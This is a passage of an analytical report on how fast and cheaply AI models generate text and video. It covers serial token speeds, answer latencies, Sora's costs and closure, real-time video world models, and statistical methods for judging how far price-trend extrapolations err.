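| The same | 1,040 | 240–400, GPT-6 Astra on GPUs | 0.23–0.38, three years early |
| Hindcast: GPT-4's gain of spring 2023 carried to December 2026 | 34,000 | 50, GPT-6 Astra | 0.0015 |
| The same | 34,000 | 750, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | 0.02 |
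| Early 2024 limit for a large model on well-used GPUs | 50 | 50, GPT-6 Astra | 1.0 |
| No change since June 2023 | 12 | 50, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2 |

From June 2023 to October 2026, the standard speed of OpenAI's best model doubled about every 19 months. The naive extrapolation predicted a speed 680 times too high, while a forecast of no change would have been four times too low.

Steinhardt's standard forecast of 42 tokens a second in 2030 will probably turn out too low. If speed had risen towards it at a steady rate, it would have been about 23 in October 2026, less than half the actual 50. But 50 is well inside his range, and companies could use further gains in chips and software to run larger models, as the makers of image generators did. He stopped at five times human speed because he thought more would be of little use. That makes sense for a person reading an answer, but not for an agent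 that writes code, runs it and reads the result many times before anyone looks at the outcome. OpenAI and Nvidia give agents as the main use for their fastest services.

The early 2024 limit was the most accurate, although its author was describing GPUs of the time, not making a forecast. It applies only to chips used efficiently, so the paid fast modes don't contradict it. Standard speeds of 54 and 68 tokens a second are slightly over the limit, but speculative decoding alone could explain that.

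### The wait for a finished answer

Serial speed is only part of what a user waits for:

time to a finished answer = time before writing starts + tokens written ÷ serial speed + time spent on tools

In June 2023, GPT-4 took about 42 seconds to write a 500-token answer. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would finish an answer of that length in 10 seconds. If it first writes 4,500 reasoning tokens, the answer takes 100 seconds, more than twice as long as GPT-4 took, although the model writes about four times as fast. Falling prices can offset the added expense of the reasoning tokens, but not the added wait.

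Fronset's *Inference Latency Benchmarking* (2026), from October, gives median waits for complete answers in a small company's own workload:

| Task | Model | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a language | GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.86 seconds |
| Identifying a language | Muse Spark 1.1 | 5.4 seconds |
| Extracting structured data | GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 seconds |
| Extracting structured data | GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 seconds |
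| Extracting structured data | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 seconds |
| Matching topics to clients | Muse Spark 1.1 | 69 seconds |
| Extracting structured data | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 244 seconds |

Many of these medians come from only about 30 to 45 calls, and Fronset didn't check the quality of the answers. Still, the same model can take 13 times as long on one task as on another, which is nearly as large as the speedup of up to 14 times that OpenAI advertises for its fastest mode. If GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole 44 seconds writing at 54 tokens a second, it wrote about 2,400 tokens. The quickest services start writing almost immediately. In July, Artificial Analysis measured a delay of 0.35 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

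Whole jobs also speed up by less than the writing does. The technology site tbreak reports that Cerebras found Ultrafast finished GDP-Val, a test of professional work tasks, 5.6 times faster, although the model wrote up to 14 times faster. Both figures can hold if about 12% of the original time went on something other than writing, such as running tools or reading the prompt. This time doesn't shrink when the model writes faster, so it would make up about two-thirds of the time that remains. Even infinitely fast writing would then speed up these jobs by less than nine times, much as fixed work limited one-step image generators.

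The other way to shorten the wait is to write fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens than the models before them. Writing fewer tokens can shorten the wait more than raising serial speed. In 2025, the number of tokens needed for the same FrontierMath score fell 8.6-fold in eight months. At a constant speed, with tokens written one after another, that alone would have cut the wait by the same factor, while OpenAI took 40 months to raise its standard speed fourfold.

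### Gwern's case for milliseconds

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern argued that all these speeds are far from any physical limit. He started from a demonstration in which Cerebras ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He wouldn't be surprised if that time could fall to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold reduction or a little over seven halvings. He gave no date, so his estimate can't be scored yet.

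He lists ten ways to get there. Some make each step faster, such as running chips at higher clock speeds with aggressive cooling, building a model's weights permanently into a chip, or computing with light. Most of the others reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A programming language designed for models could express a program in far fewer tokens. Developers could train a model to reason in a few passes instead of writing its reasoning out, merge several thin layers into one wide one, or run several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keep the best. While a user is deciding how to reply to a question, the model could already be working on the most likely replies.

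Reducing the number of steps avoids Erdil's limit, because chips that do fewer multiplications in a row also exchange fewer messages. Gwern's figure is therefore compatible with Erdil's model, which takes the network and the number of tokens as given. But the figure depends on nearly all the savings working together. Ten improvements of 1.65-fold each could produce a 150-fold gain, but a model that has already learned to reason briefly has less reasoning left to compress, and merging layers may make it less capable. Companies also tend to use such gains to run more capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, runs on Cerebras hardware at half the speed that the Llama model reached there at least a year earlier, but is far more capable.

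Gwern doubted that anyone would need a complicated program written in 10 milliseconds rather than a few tens of milliseconds. The round trip to a distant server can take 100 milliseconds, so users of most services wouldn't notice the difference. He thought speed would matter most in contests such as high-frequency trading, where being slightly faster than a rival can decide who profits.

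## Video generators: cost per second and the wait for real time

A video generator runs in real time when it makes a second of video in a second or less, a natural speed target that text lacks. If it also makes the frames in order, people can watch the video or play inside it as it appears. By one estimate, OpenAI's Sora was 240 times too slow for real time on a single chip. Smaller systems had already reached real time, mostly by making a different kind of video.

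### Why a clip costs more than its frames

According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), Sora is a diffusion model, like Stable Diffusion. Each denoising step processes all the frames of a clip together. The network processes the compressed clip in blocks called space-time patches, each covering a small square of the picture over a few frames.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers said they don't generate video one frame after another because quality gets worse over time. Denoising the whole clip at once lets patches from different moments exchange information, so a man who walks behind a car can look the same when he reappears.

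This exchange, called attention, is expensive because the network compares every patch with every other patch. For a standard network of this type, the arithmetic in one layer is roughly

multiply-adds = 12 × n × d² + 2 × n² × d

where n is the number of patches and d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each one. The first term is the work on each patch separately, and the second is the comparisons. Doubling the length of a clip doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

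For 720p video (1280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second, we can assume that each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels over four frames and that d is 5,120. These values are plausible for a large model, but OpenAI hasn't published Sora's.

| | Patches | Share of arithmetic spent on comparisons | Arithmetic per denoising step (one picture = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 3,600 | 10% | 1 |
| 5-second clip | 108,000 | 78% | 121 |
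| 10-second clip | 216,000 | 88% | 431 |
| 20-second clip | 432,000 | 93% | 1,618 |

The 10-second clip has 60 times as many patches as the picture but needs 431 times the arithmetic. Doubling the clip to 20 seconds multiplies the arithmetic by 3.75. Developers can avoid much of this extra arithmetic by comparing each patch only with its neighbours. They probably do, since several companies now sell long clips at a flat rate per second.

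Denoising the whole clip at once also means the first frame isn't ready until the last step ends. On fast enough chips, such a generator could still make a clip in less time than it takes to play, but users couldn't steer the video as it played. A system that responds to its user, such as a game, has to make its frames in order, which brings back the loss of quality that Sora's developers wanted to avoid.

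### Forecasts from 2022 to 2024

Emad Mostaque told Weights & Biases in November 2022 that the field would have a standard model for video in three to four years. He gave no price or speed. He thought it inevitable that people would make entire films with this technology, though by combining several tools and not from a single prompt.

Mostaque's four years ended in November 2026 without the standard open model he had hoped others would build on, but one candidate had appeared. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranks models by blind votes on clips that animate a picture. In late October its top six models were too close to rank reliably, but MiniMax H3, whose weights anyone can download, was nominally first. That month Pika released an open model called H3 Flex, and the name suggests that Pika built it on MiniMax's model. Mostaque's timing may turn out to be only slightly early.

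Traders on Manifold, a prediction-market site that mostly uses play money, made more specific forecasts about Sora after OpenAI previewed it in February 2024. In one market, *How many seconds will Sora take to generate 10 seconds of video?*, they bet on how long the market's creator would wait for a 10-second clip at 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels). The market would resolve to the number of seconds as a percentage, capped at 100%. The price stood at 84%.

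Because of the cap, that price doesn't necessarily mean traders expected an 84-second wait. They would also have set it at 84 if they saw an 80% chance of a wait over 100 seconds and a 20% chance of a 20-second wait. The market had still not resolved by July 2025, because 1080p video needed a $200 subscription. The creator didn't want to buy one and offered to accept someone else's screen recording instead.

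Later measurements suggest that the answer would have been the maximum. *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports average waits per clip from Artificial Analysis, without stating the length of the clips:

| Model | Average wait, seconds |
|---|---|
| Vidu Q2 | 39 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 89 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 110 |
| MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 | 167 |
| OpenAI Sora 2 Pro | 448 |

Sora 2 Pro, the better of OpenAI's two Sora 2 models, took more than seven minutes, over five times the 84-second figure. It was also newer and more capable than the model the traders were betting on.

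The second market, *How much will it cost to generate 10 minutes of video*, did resolve. It offered four answers for video at 720p: $1, $5, $25 and $125. One trader who bet against the highest wrote that they couldn't imagine OpenAI releasing Sora at that price. Under the rates OpenAI published in December 2024, a 20-second clip cost 540 credits and a dollar bought 50 credits, so ten minutes cost 16,200 credits, or $324. The market resolved to $125, the closest option, although the actual price was 2.6 times that.

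### What a Sora clip cost OpenAI

OpenAI released Sora as a phone app at the end of September 2025, with a new model, Sora 2. Users typed in a scene, often starring themselves, and got a 10-second clip a few minutes later. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

Sacra's *Why Sora failed* estimates that each 10-second clip took about 40 minutes of GPU time and cost about $1.30. These figures imply a rent of $1.95 per GPU-hour, close to the price of a one-year H100 contract at the time. The 40 minutes are a total across all the chips working on the clip, so users waited only a few minutes.

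OpenAI's prices are roughly in line with this estimate. Artificial Analysis's *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Sora 2 at $6 a minute in June 2026, or $1 for ten seconds. If the estimate is right, OpenAI lost about 30 cents on every ten-second clip it sold to developers.

Estimates of what Sora cost to run differ 15-fold. Sacra estimates that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day generating video, or $5.4 billion a year. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* (2026) repeats the $15 million as the cost of running the app. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that Sora was losing about $1 million a day, according to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Sora's revenue, which PetaPixel puts at $1.4 million in total, is too small to explain the gap between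 that loss and the $15 million cost.

Dividing each figure by $1.30 gives the number of clips it would pay for:

| Daily cost | Clips a day | Clips per user, with 1 million daily users | Clips per user, with 500,000 | GPUs running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 770,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 21,000 |
| $15 million | 11.5 million | 11.5 | 23 | 320,000 |

Jin and Toonkel report that the number of users peaked at around a million soon after launch and then fell below 500,000. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the limit for non-subscribers as about five clips a day. The $15 million figure would require the average user to make at least twice that many. It could be roughly right for a short period after launch if the limits were looser then, but $1 million is much more plausible for the months before the closure.

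Even at the lower figure, a free user who made five clips a day cost OpenAI $6.50 a day, or about $195 a month. If the Sora app lost $1 million a day throughout its six months, it lost about $175 million in total, over 100 times the revenue PetaPixel reports. That revenue probably leaves out some income, since most of what Sora brought in came from people who paid for ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Why OpenAI closed it

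OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut down Sora, closing the app in April and the developer service in September. It also dropped its plan to add video generation to ChatGPT, and a deal in which Disney would have invested $1 billion fell through.

Monthly downloads of the app had already fallen from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February, by Sacra's count. But OpenAI has kept unprofitable products before, and it could afford to lose $1 million a day. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced $10 billion of extra investment at about the same time, enough to cover the loss for 27 years.

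OpenAI was shorter of chips than of money. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of computing power at all the leading AI companies, and GPU rents were climbing steeply in the same months. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new language model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Altman explaining that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies.

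Commentators disagree about which cause mattered most. Boing Boing concludes that OpenAI realised Sora would never be profitable. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down* argues that the company was desperate for computing power and that the bills didn't cause the closure. The best evidence for Tangermann's view is that OpenAI's researchers were about to train a new video model for ChatGPT, and the company cancelled the training run after working out the cost. The decline of the separate Sora app doesn't explain that decision, because ChatGPT has an enormous audience.

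Weak demand explains why Sora was so easy to cut. Most of its users weren't paying, and if they had been, it would have been worth keeping its 21,000 GPUs busy. Faster falls in cost wouldn't have made Sora worth running soon enough. Even if the cost of a clip had halved every four months after the closure, the same use would still have cost about $250,000 a day by late November.

The rest of the market did not shrink either. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reports that Kling, the video business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, raised 19.8 billion yuan in early November at a valuation of about $18 billion, more than Kuaishou's own market value in Hong Kong.

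### From 240 times too slow to real time

Forty minutes is 2,400 seconds, so one chip making a 10-second clip runs 240 times slower than real time. That is 7.9 halvings. How long they take depends entirely on the halving time:

| Assumed pace | Halving time | Time needed | Real time on one chip, counting from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, near the tenfold yearly fall that Altman described | 4 months | 32 months | May 2028 |
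| Slow | 12 months | 7.9 years | August 2033 |
| Better chips alone, at Epoch AI's 30% a year | 32 months | 21 years | 2046 |

The last row shows that most of the improvement has to come from the models and software. A forecast like this is also imprecise, because data from language models could reasonably support either of the first two halving times, and they lead to dates five years apart.

These dates are for one chip. A provider can shorten the wait by using several chips per clip, but this doesn't reduce the cost, and exchanging data between the chips takes up some of the time saved.

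Speed and cost also vary widely between models. Aigazine reports that Pruna AI's P-Video made a 5-second 720p clip in about 10 seconds, and that Artificial Analysis found it the fastest and cheapest of the models it compared. Halving P-Video's generation time would bring it to about real time. It cost $1.20 a minute, a fifth of the price of Sora 2.

### The systems that run in real time

The first well-known real-time result came more than a year before the Sora app. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024), by researchers mostly at Google, describes a version of Stable Diffusion that simulates the 1993 shooting game Doom without running any game code. The researchers trained it to predict the next frame from the player's key presses and the last few seconds of play. It takes four denoising steps per frame and produces 20 frames a second on one chip, or one every 50 milliseconds,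 including the time to decode the picture.

Most of the speed comes from generating fewer pixels in fewer steps. At 320 by 240 pixels a frame, the video has 1.5 million pixels a second, compared with 22 million for 720p video at 24 frames a second. That 14-fold reduction equals 3.8 halvings, and going from 50 steps to four equals another 3.6. If Sora used about 50 steps (OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number), these two changes alone would account for 7.4 of the 7.9 halvings that separated it from real time.

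The Doom model also avoids the growth in attention computation. Its input covers only a short, fixed stretch of recent play, so each frame takes the same amount of computation however long the game lasts. The model therefore has no record of earlier events, apart from what is still visible on the screen, and it can simulate only one game.

Later systems removed some of these restrictions. In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which generates scenes from a text description and lets the user move through them at 720p and 24 frames a second. In January 2026 the Chinese company behind the PixVerse video models released PixVerse R1. *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (王, 2026) describes it as the world's first real-time world model at 1080p. A world model here means a generator that keeps a simulated scene going and responds to the user's actions.

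Between the Doom model and PixVerse R1, the number of pixels in a real-time frame rose 27-fold in 17 months, doubling about every 3.6 months. This growth doesn't measure the change in cost, because the Doom model ran on one chip and a company can reach real time at a higher resolution by using more chips.

The forecast of real-time generation in 2028 or 2033 applies only to clips of Sora's quality made on a single chip. AI could already generate some video in real time in 2024, but it still can't generate a good film scene that fast.

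### What a second of video cost in late 2026

Companies usually charge for video by the second. The prices below come from Artificial Analysis' October ranking, its November ranking of open models (*AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*), and news reports on three launches. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, a Chinese report on the price war, covers Vidu. gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) covers Google's model, and 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) covers MAGI-2. Yuan prices are converted at about 7 yuan to the dollar.

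| Model | Price per second | Price of a 10-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | $0.57 | $5.69 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| Wan 3.0 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | $0.15 | $1.52 |
| MiniMax H3 | $0.08 | $0.80 |
| MAGI-2, 1080p | $0.07 | $0.70 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $0.07 | $0.70 |
| FLUX 3 Max, 720p | $0.04 | $0.43 |
| Pika H3 Flex | $0.04 | $0.35 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview, lowest rate | $0.01 | $0.13 |

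Price is a poor indicator of quality here. Voters ranked Seedance 2.5 and FLUX 3 Max equally, although Seedance costs 13 times as much. Resolution accounts for some of that price difference, and for part of the apparent price drop from Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 to 1.2. Google cut the price by about 30%, so the old price at 720p was around $0.10, not the $0.15 that Artificial Analysis lists.

Sellers' price comparisons also need care. 界面 reports that MAGI-2 costs a tenth as much as Seedance 2.5, while 自由時報's *AI影片生成再掀價格戰！MAGI-2一次生成30秒 費用不到Seedance 2.5的六分之一* (2026) puts it at less than a sixth. Using Artificial Analysis' price for Seedance, MAGI-2 costs about an eighth as much.

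Prices of existing models moved in both directions. Between June and late October, the listed price of Kling 3.0 at 1080p halved, from $20.16 to $10.08 a minute. Veo 3.1 stayed at $24 a minute, and LTX-2.3 Fast, a small open model, rose by half, from $2.40 to $3.60. The June prices are for video generated from text and the October prices are for video generated from an image, so some of these changes may reflect different settings.

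As with language models, the halving time at a fixed quality depends on the starting price. Veo 3.1 came out in January 2026. By October, FLUX 3 Max, which voters clearly preferred, cost $2.55 a minute. Measured from Veo 3.1's $24 a minute, the price of matching its quality halved every 2.8 months. But Google also released Veo 3.1 Fast in January, which scored about as well and was listed at $7.20 a minute in October. Measured from that price, the halving time was six months.

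None of these figures includes failed attempts. DoNews' reviewers spent 100 yuan on a few test clips and complained that characters' faces changed between shots and Chinese shop signs were garbled. They argued that the real cost of a video includes retries. If only one clip in four is usable, a price of $0.07 a second becomes $0.28 per usable second. Better models could make finished video cheaper even at the same price per second.

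### The forecasts against the prices

Prices also give a rough test of the two halving times for Sora. If a company doesn't sell below cost, the price of a clip limits how much GPU time went into it. At October's average H100 rent of $2.74 an hour, the $0.70 that Google charges for ten seconds of video would pay for 15 minutes of GPU time, which on one GPU is 92 times slower than real time. Vidu's lowest rate would pay for under three minutes, or 17 times slower.

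By November 2026, 13 months after the Sora app came out, the figure would have fallen from 240 to 25 if it had halved every four months, and to 113 if it had halved every year. Google's price is near the slow forecast and Vidu's is slightly below the fast one. The test is crude because Google uses its own chips, its price includes a profit margin of unknown size, and Vidu set its rate during a price war, when companies are likely to sell below cost. Video at Vidu's lowest rate probably also has lower resolution and quality than Sora's.

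The longest price series starts in December 2024, when ten minutes of 720p video from Sora cost $324, or $0.54 a second. In November 2026, Google charged $0.07 a second for the same resolution. That is 7.7 times less, so the price halved about every eight months. The hindcast below starts from the same Sora price and applies Altman's rule that prices fall tenfold each year.

| Forecast or hindcast | Forecast | Outcome | Error factor |
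|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, wait for a 10-second Sora clip | 84 seconds, with a cap at 100 | 448 seconds, Sora 2 Pro, clip length unstated | Up to 5.3 |
| Manifold, ten minutes of Sora video, highest option | $125 | $324 | 2.6 |
| Hindcast: $0.54 a second in December 2024, falling tenfold a year | $0.0067, November 2026 | $0.07, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 10 |
| No change from $0.54 | $0.54 | $0.07 | 0.13 |

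The price predicted by the tenfold rule was too low by about as much as a forecast of no change was too high. The price per second also doesn't reflect that Google's model is better than the first Sora.

At the cheap end, prices may not have fallen. Before Sora's launch, another trader in the Manifold market on cost pointed out that Vidu charged about $50 a month for 80 minutes of video, or one cent a second. The lowest rate for Vidu Q4 Preview in October 2026 was 0.09 yuan (1.3 cents) a second. The first price is for a subscription and the second for developers, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the newer model makes 4K video and can work from 15 reference pictures, so two years of progress seem to have brought Vidu's customers better video rather than lower prices.

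## How large an error to expect

Halving times of four months and twelve months are both defensible for video, and they give dates for real-time film clips that are five years apart. AI price records are too short to show how far to trust either estimate. But researchers have tested extrapolation thousands of times on decades of yearly costs for solar panels, memory chips, chemicals and dozens of other products.

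### Exponential trends in other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six forecasting rules on yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasts from a series of starting years, predicting later costs from only the earlier data.

The two best were close rivals. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by a constant percentage a year, which is naive extrapolation under another name. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, ties cost to experience instead of time:

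cost = c × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Wright's law, which says that each doubling of everything produced so far cuts the cost by the same percentage, forecast slightly better than the other rules, but errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between rules. Using Moore's law and data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about twofold either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an error of about fivefold.

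The two laws agree so well because production usually grows exponentially too. In the solar panel data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), cumulative production grew 37% a year, so it doubled every 2.2 years. Cost fell 11% a year, or 23% over 2.2 years, which matches the fall per doubling that Wright's law gives. Across 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

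The laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of AI use changes. If use grows more slowly, as Google's token count did in late 2025, Wright's law implies that prices will fall more slowly too. Testing this would require a count of all the tokens ever produced by models of a given ability, but most published counts combine tokens from models of every size.

### Extrapolation against expert forecasts

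Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether experts predict energy technology costs better than trend lines do. They compared forecasts from structured expert surveys and from four statistical methods based on Moore's or Wright's law with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen.

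The median statistical forecast was closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies. The statistical ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the researchers caution that results for six related technologies over one period don't show that models generally beat experts.

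Both approaches put costs too high for five of the six technologies. Forecasts from large energy-economy models did worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,905 of them for the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projected fall reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by a factor of 5, compared with a projected factor of 1.3.

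Energy forecasts usually underestimated progress, while most naive forecasts of AI costs overestimated it, so the direction of error doesn't carry over from one field to another. Meng and her co-authors suggest that energy policies sped up progress after the forecasts began.

### Why the error grows with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the yearly volatility. The effect of each shock lasts, so an unusually large fall in cost in one year lowers the starting point for every year after it.

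The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then projects it τ years ahead. The error comes from two places:

1. **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance K² (variance is the standard deviation squared). The variances of independent shocks add up, which gives K² × τ.
2. **A wrong drift.** An average of m noisy changes has variance K² ÷ m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, so any mistake in it also grows τ-fold, and its variance grows τ²-fold. That gives K² × τ² ÷ m.

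Past shocks don't affect future ones in this model, so the two parts add:

error variance = K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Mismeasuring the trend causes half of the forecast error when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data reach back, and most of it when the forecast looks further ahead.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, after dropping 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years, and a version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer horizons progress was somewhat slower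 than forecast.

The sample makes extrapolation look a little more accurate than it was, because it excludes 13 failures that were identified from the complete record. A forecaster who saw costs fall for a few years in one of those technologies would have extrapolated the trend and been wrong.

### An example the size of AI's price trends

Suppose the price of some ability has fallen tenfold a year for three years and now stands at $1 per million tokens. Two years ahead, the naive forecast is $0.01. Assume that K is half an order of magnitude, which means that a typical year's fall lies between about 3-fold and 32-fold. With m = 3 and τ = 2:

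- error variance = 0.5² × (2 + 4 ÷ 3) = 0.83
- standard deviation = √0.83 = 0.91 orders of magnitude
- 95% range = 1.96 × 0.91 = 1.79 orders of magnitude either way, a factor of about 60

The forecast range therefore runs from $0.00016 to $0.61. At the top of that range, the price falls by only 39% in two years instead of 99%. Half of all outcomes should be within a factor of four of the central forecast.

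With ten years of history, the range would still be 33-fold either way. Perfect knowledge of the trend would only narrow it to 24-fold, because future shocks could not be predicted.

The result depends heavily on K:

| Yearly volatility K, in orders of magnitude | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 0.25 | 3.7-fold | 7.8-fold | 16-fold |
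| 0.5 | 14-fold | 60-fold | 250-fold |

Each entry gives the 95% range in either direction for a forecast based on three years of data. The top row is roughly right for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data.

Setting K at half an order of magnitude is an assumption, but they found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile. The fastest they studied was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell 57% a year. If the same relation held for a cost that falls 90% a year, K would be 0.4 or 0.77 orders of magnitude, depending on which of their two fitted curves is used. The two-year range would then be 27-fold or about 560-fold. This extrapolates far beyond their data, so it shows only that 0.5 isn't unreasonably high.

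### Where AI price series break the assumptions

Few AI series are long enough to measure K. An estimate from just three yearly changes is so unreliable that the expected squared error is infinite, and the 95% range in the example widens from 60-fold to more than 8,000-fold.

In this model, the estimated drift depends only on the first price, the last price and the time between them, which is why the choice of starting date mattered so much for the price of GPT-3's ability. Collecting prices every month would improve the estimate of K but not of the drift.

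The formula also needs a unit that stays the same, such as a kilowatt-hour. Farmer and Lafond admit that a television doesn't meet this requirement, because sets have improved so much. A test score is a fixed unit only while the test remains informative, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that models have come close to full marks within months on tests meant to last for years. The forecaster then has to switch to a harder test with a different price level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to avoid this by placing many tests on one scale of ability. On that scale, a hindcast from September 2024 slightly underestimated later progress, but it covered ability, not prices. A similar scale for prices would have every weakness of the tests behind it.

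A list of record-low prices leaves out price increases, so the volatility measured from it is too small and the forecast range too narrow. Du plots milestone prices of this kind, which fell 600-fold from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Ordinary cost series include increases, such as the rise in solar panel costs when materials became scarce.

Sudden gains that can't recur cause the largest errors, because they distort the trend as well as the range. For example, a price might fall threefold one year, threefold the next and 30-fold the year after, with a tenfold part of the last fall coming from a company giving up its profit margin. The average fall is 6.5-fold a year, which projects to a 42-fold fall over the next two years. If the underlying rate of threefold a year continues, the price falls only ninefold, and the error factor is 4.6. A one-off saving always makes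 the next forecast too optimistic, whereas random shocks can push it either way.

The technologies Farmer and Lafond studied also had breaks in their trends, and extrapolation still worked. But those series span many years and mostly changed slowly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, in one day, which is more than the K assumed above for a whole year.

### Modelling the causes separately

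A forecaster can split a price into parts, forecast each one and multiply the results. Chips, algorithms and profit margins are the obvious parts for token prices, since they differ in how long they can keep improving.

The classic evidence that splitting an estimate into parts helps comes from guesses about almanac facts. In MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), 280 people recruited through a student newspaper estimated ten quantities, either directly or by parts. For six very large quantities, such as the number of car accidents a year, splitting reduced the median error from about 27-fold to about 8-fold. That is roughly a threefold improvement, though MacGregor and Armstrong call it roughly 20-fold because they subtracted one error ratio from the other instead of dividing. For four small quantities, splitting usually increased the error. The typical error for the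 number of Argentine immigrants rose from 5-fold to 47-fold.

Splitting a forecast into parts doesn't help when people estimate the parts no better than the whole, or when their errors all go in the same direction. Multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high. A forecaster who overestimates the effects of chips, algorithms and competition won't get a better forecast by estimating each one separately.

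Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2014), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, cite three later experiments in which splitting reduced the median error by 36%, 50% and 67%. They also report finding no study in which any of their 28 guidelines, including this one, harmed accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the Argentine immigrants example unless the guideline covers only very uncertain quantities, which surely include token prices two years ahead.

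Excluding the effect of falling margins, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply a tenfold fall in price between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 32-fold under Altman's rule. In a rough check against Zhu's prices, using the smaller fall cuts the error factor from 9 to about 3 for the top quarter of models and from 16 to 5 for the median, although a forecast of no change would still have been closer for the median. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman because the estimates use data up to November 2025, which covers part of the forecast period.

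How the cost is split also affects the forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 analysis of electrolysers, found that several reasonable splits gave materially different forecasts from the same learning rate.

### Floors and damped trends

Adding a floor to a forecast means assuming that the cost will never fall below some level. Way and colleagues found that actual solar power costs repeatedly fell below the floors energy modellers had set, and they know of no good evidence for using floors.

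A lower limit based on counting the necessary steps is safer than one based on intuition about how far the cost can fall. For example, every generated image needs at least one network pass. The fixed work around that pass also seemed to be a lower limit until StreamDiffusion removed almost all of it, so anyone who sets a limit has to state which design it applies to.

A forecaster can also damp the trend, which means assuming that it weakens a little each year. For example, if a price that has been falling tenfold a year (one order of magnitude) falls by 0.8 orders of magnitude next year and 0.64 the year after, it drops 28-fold in two years instead of 100-fold. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (1990) tested this method on 1,001 data series of many kinds. Damping was considerably more accurate than projecting the trend in a straight line, especially far ahead.

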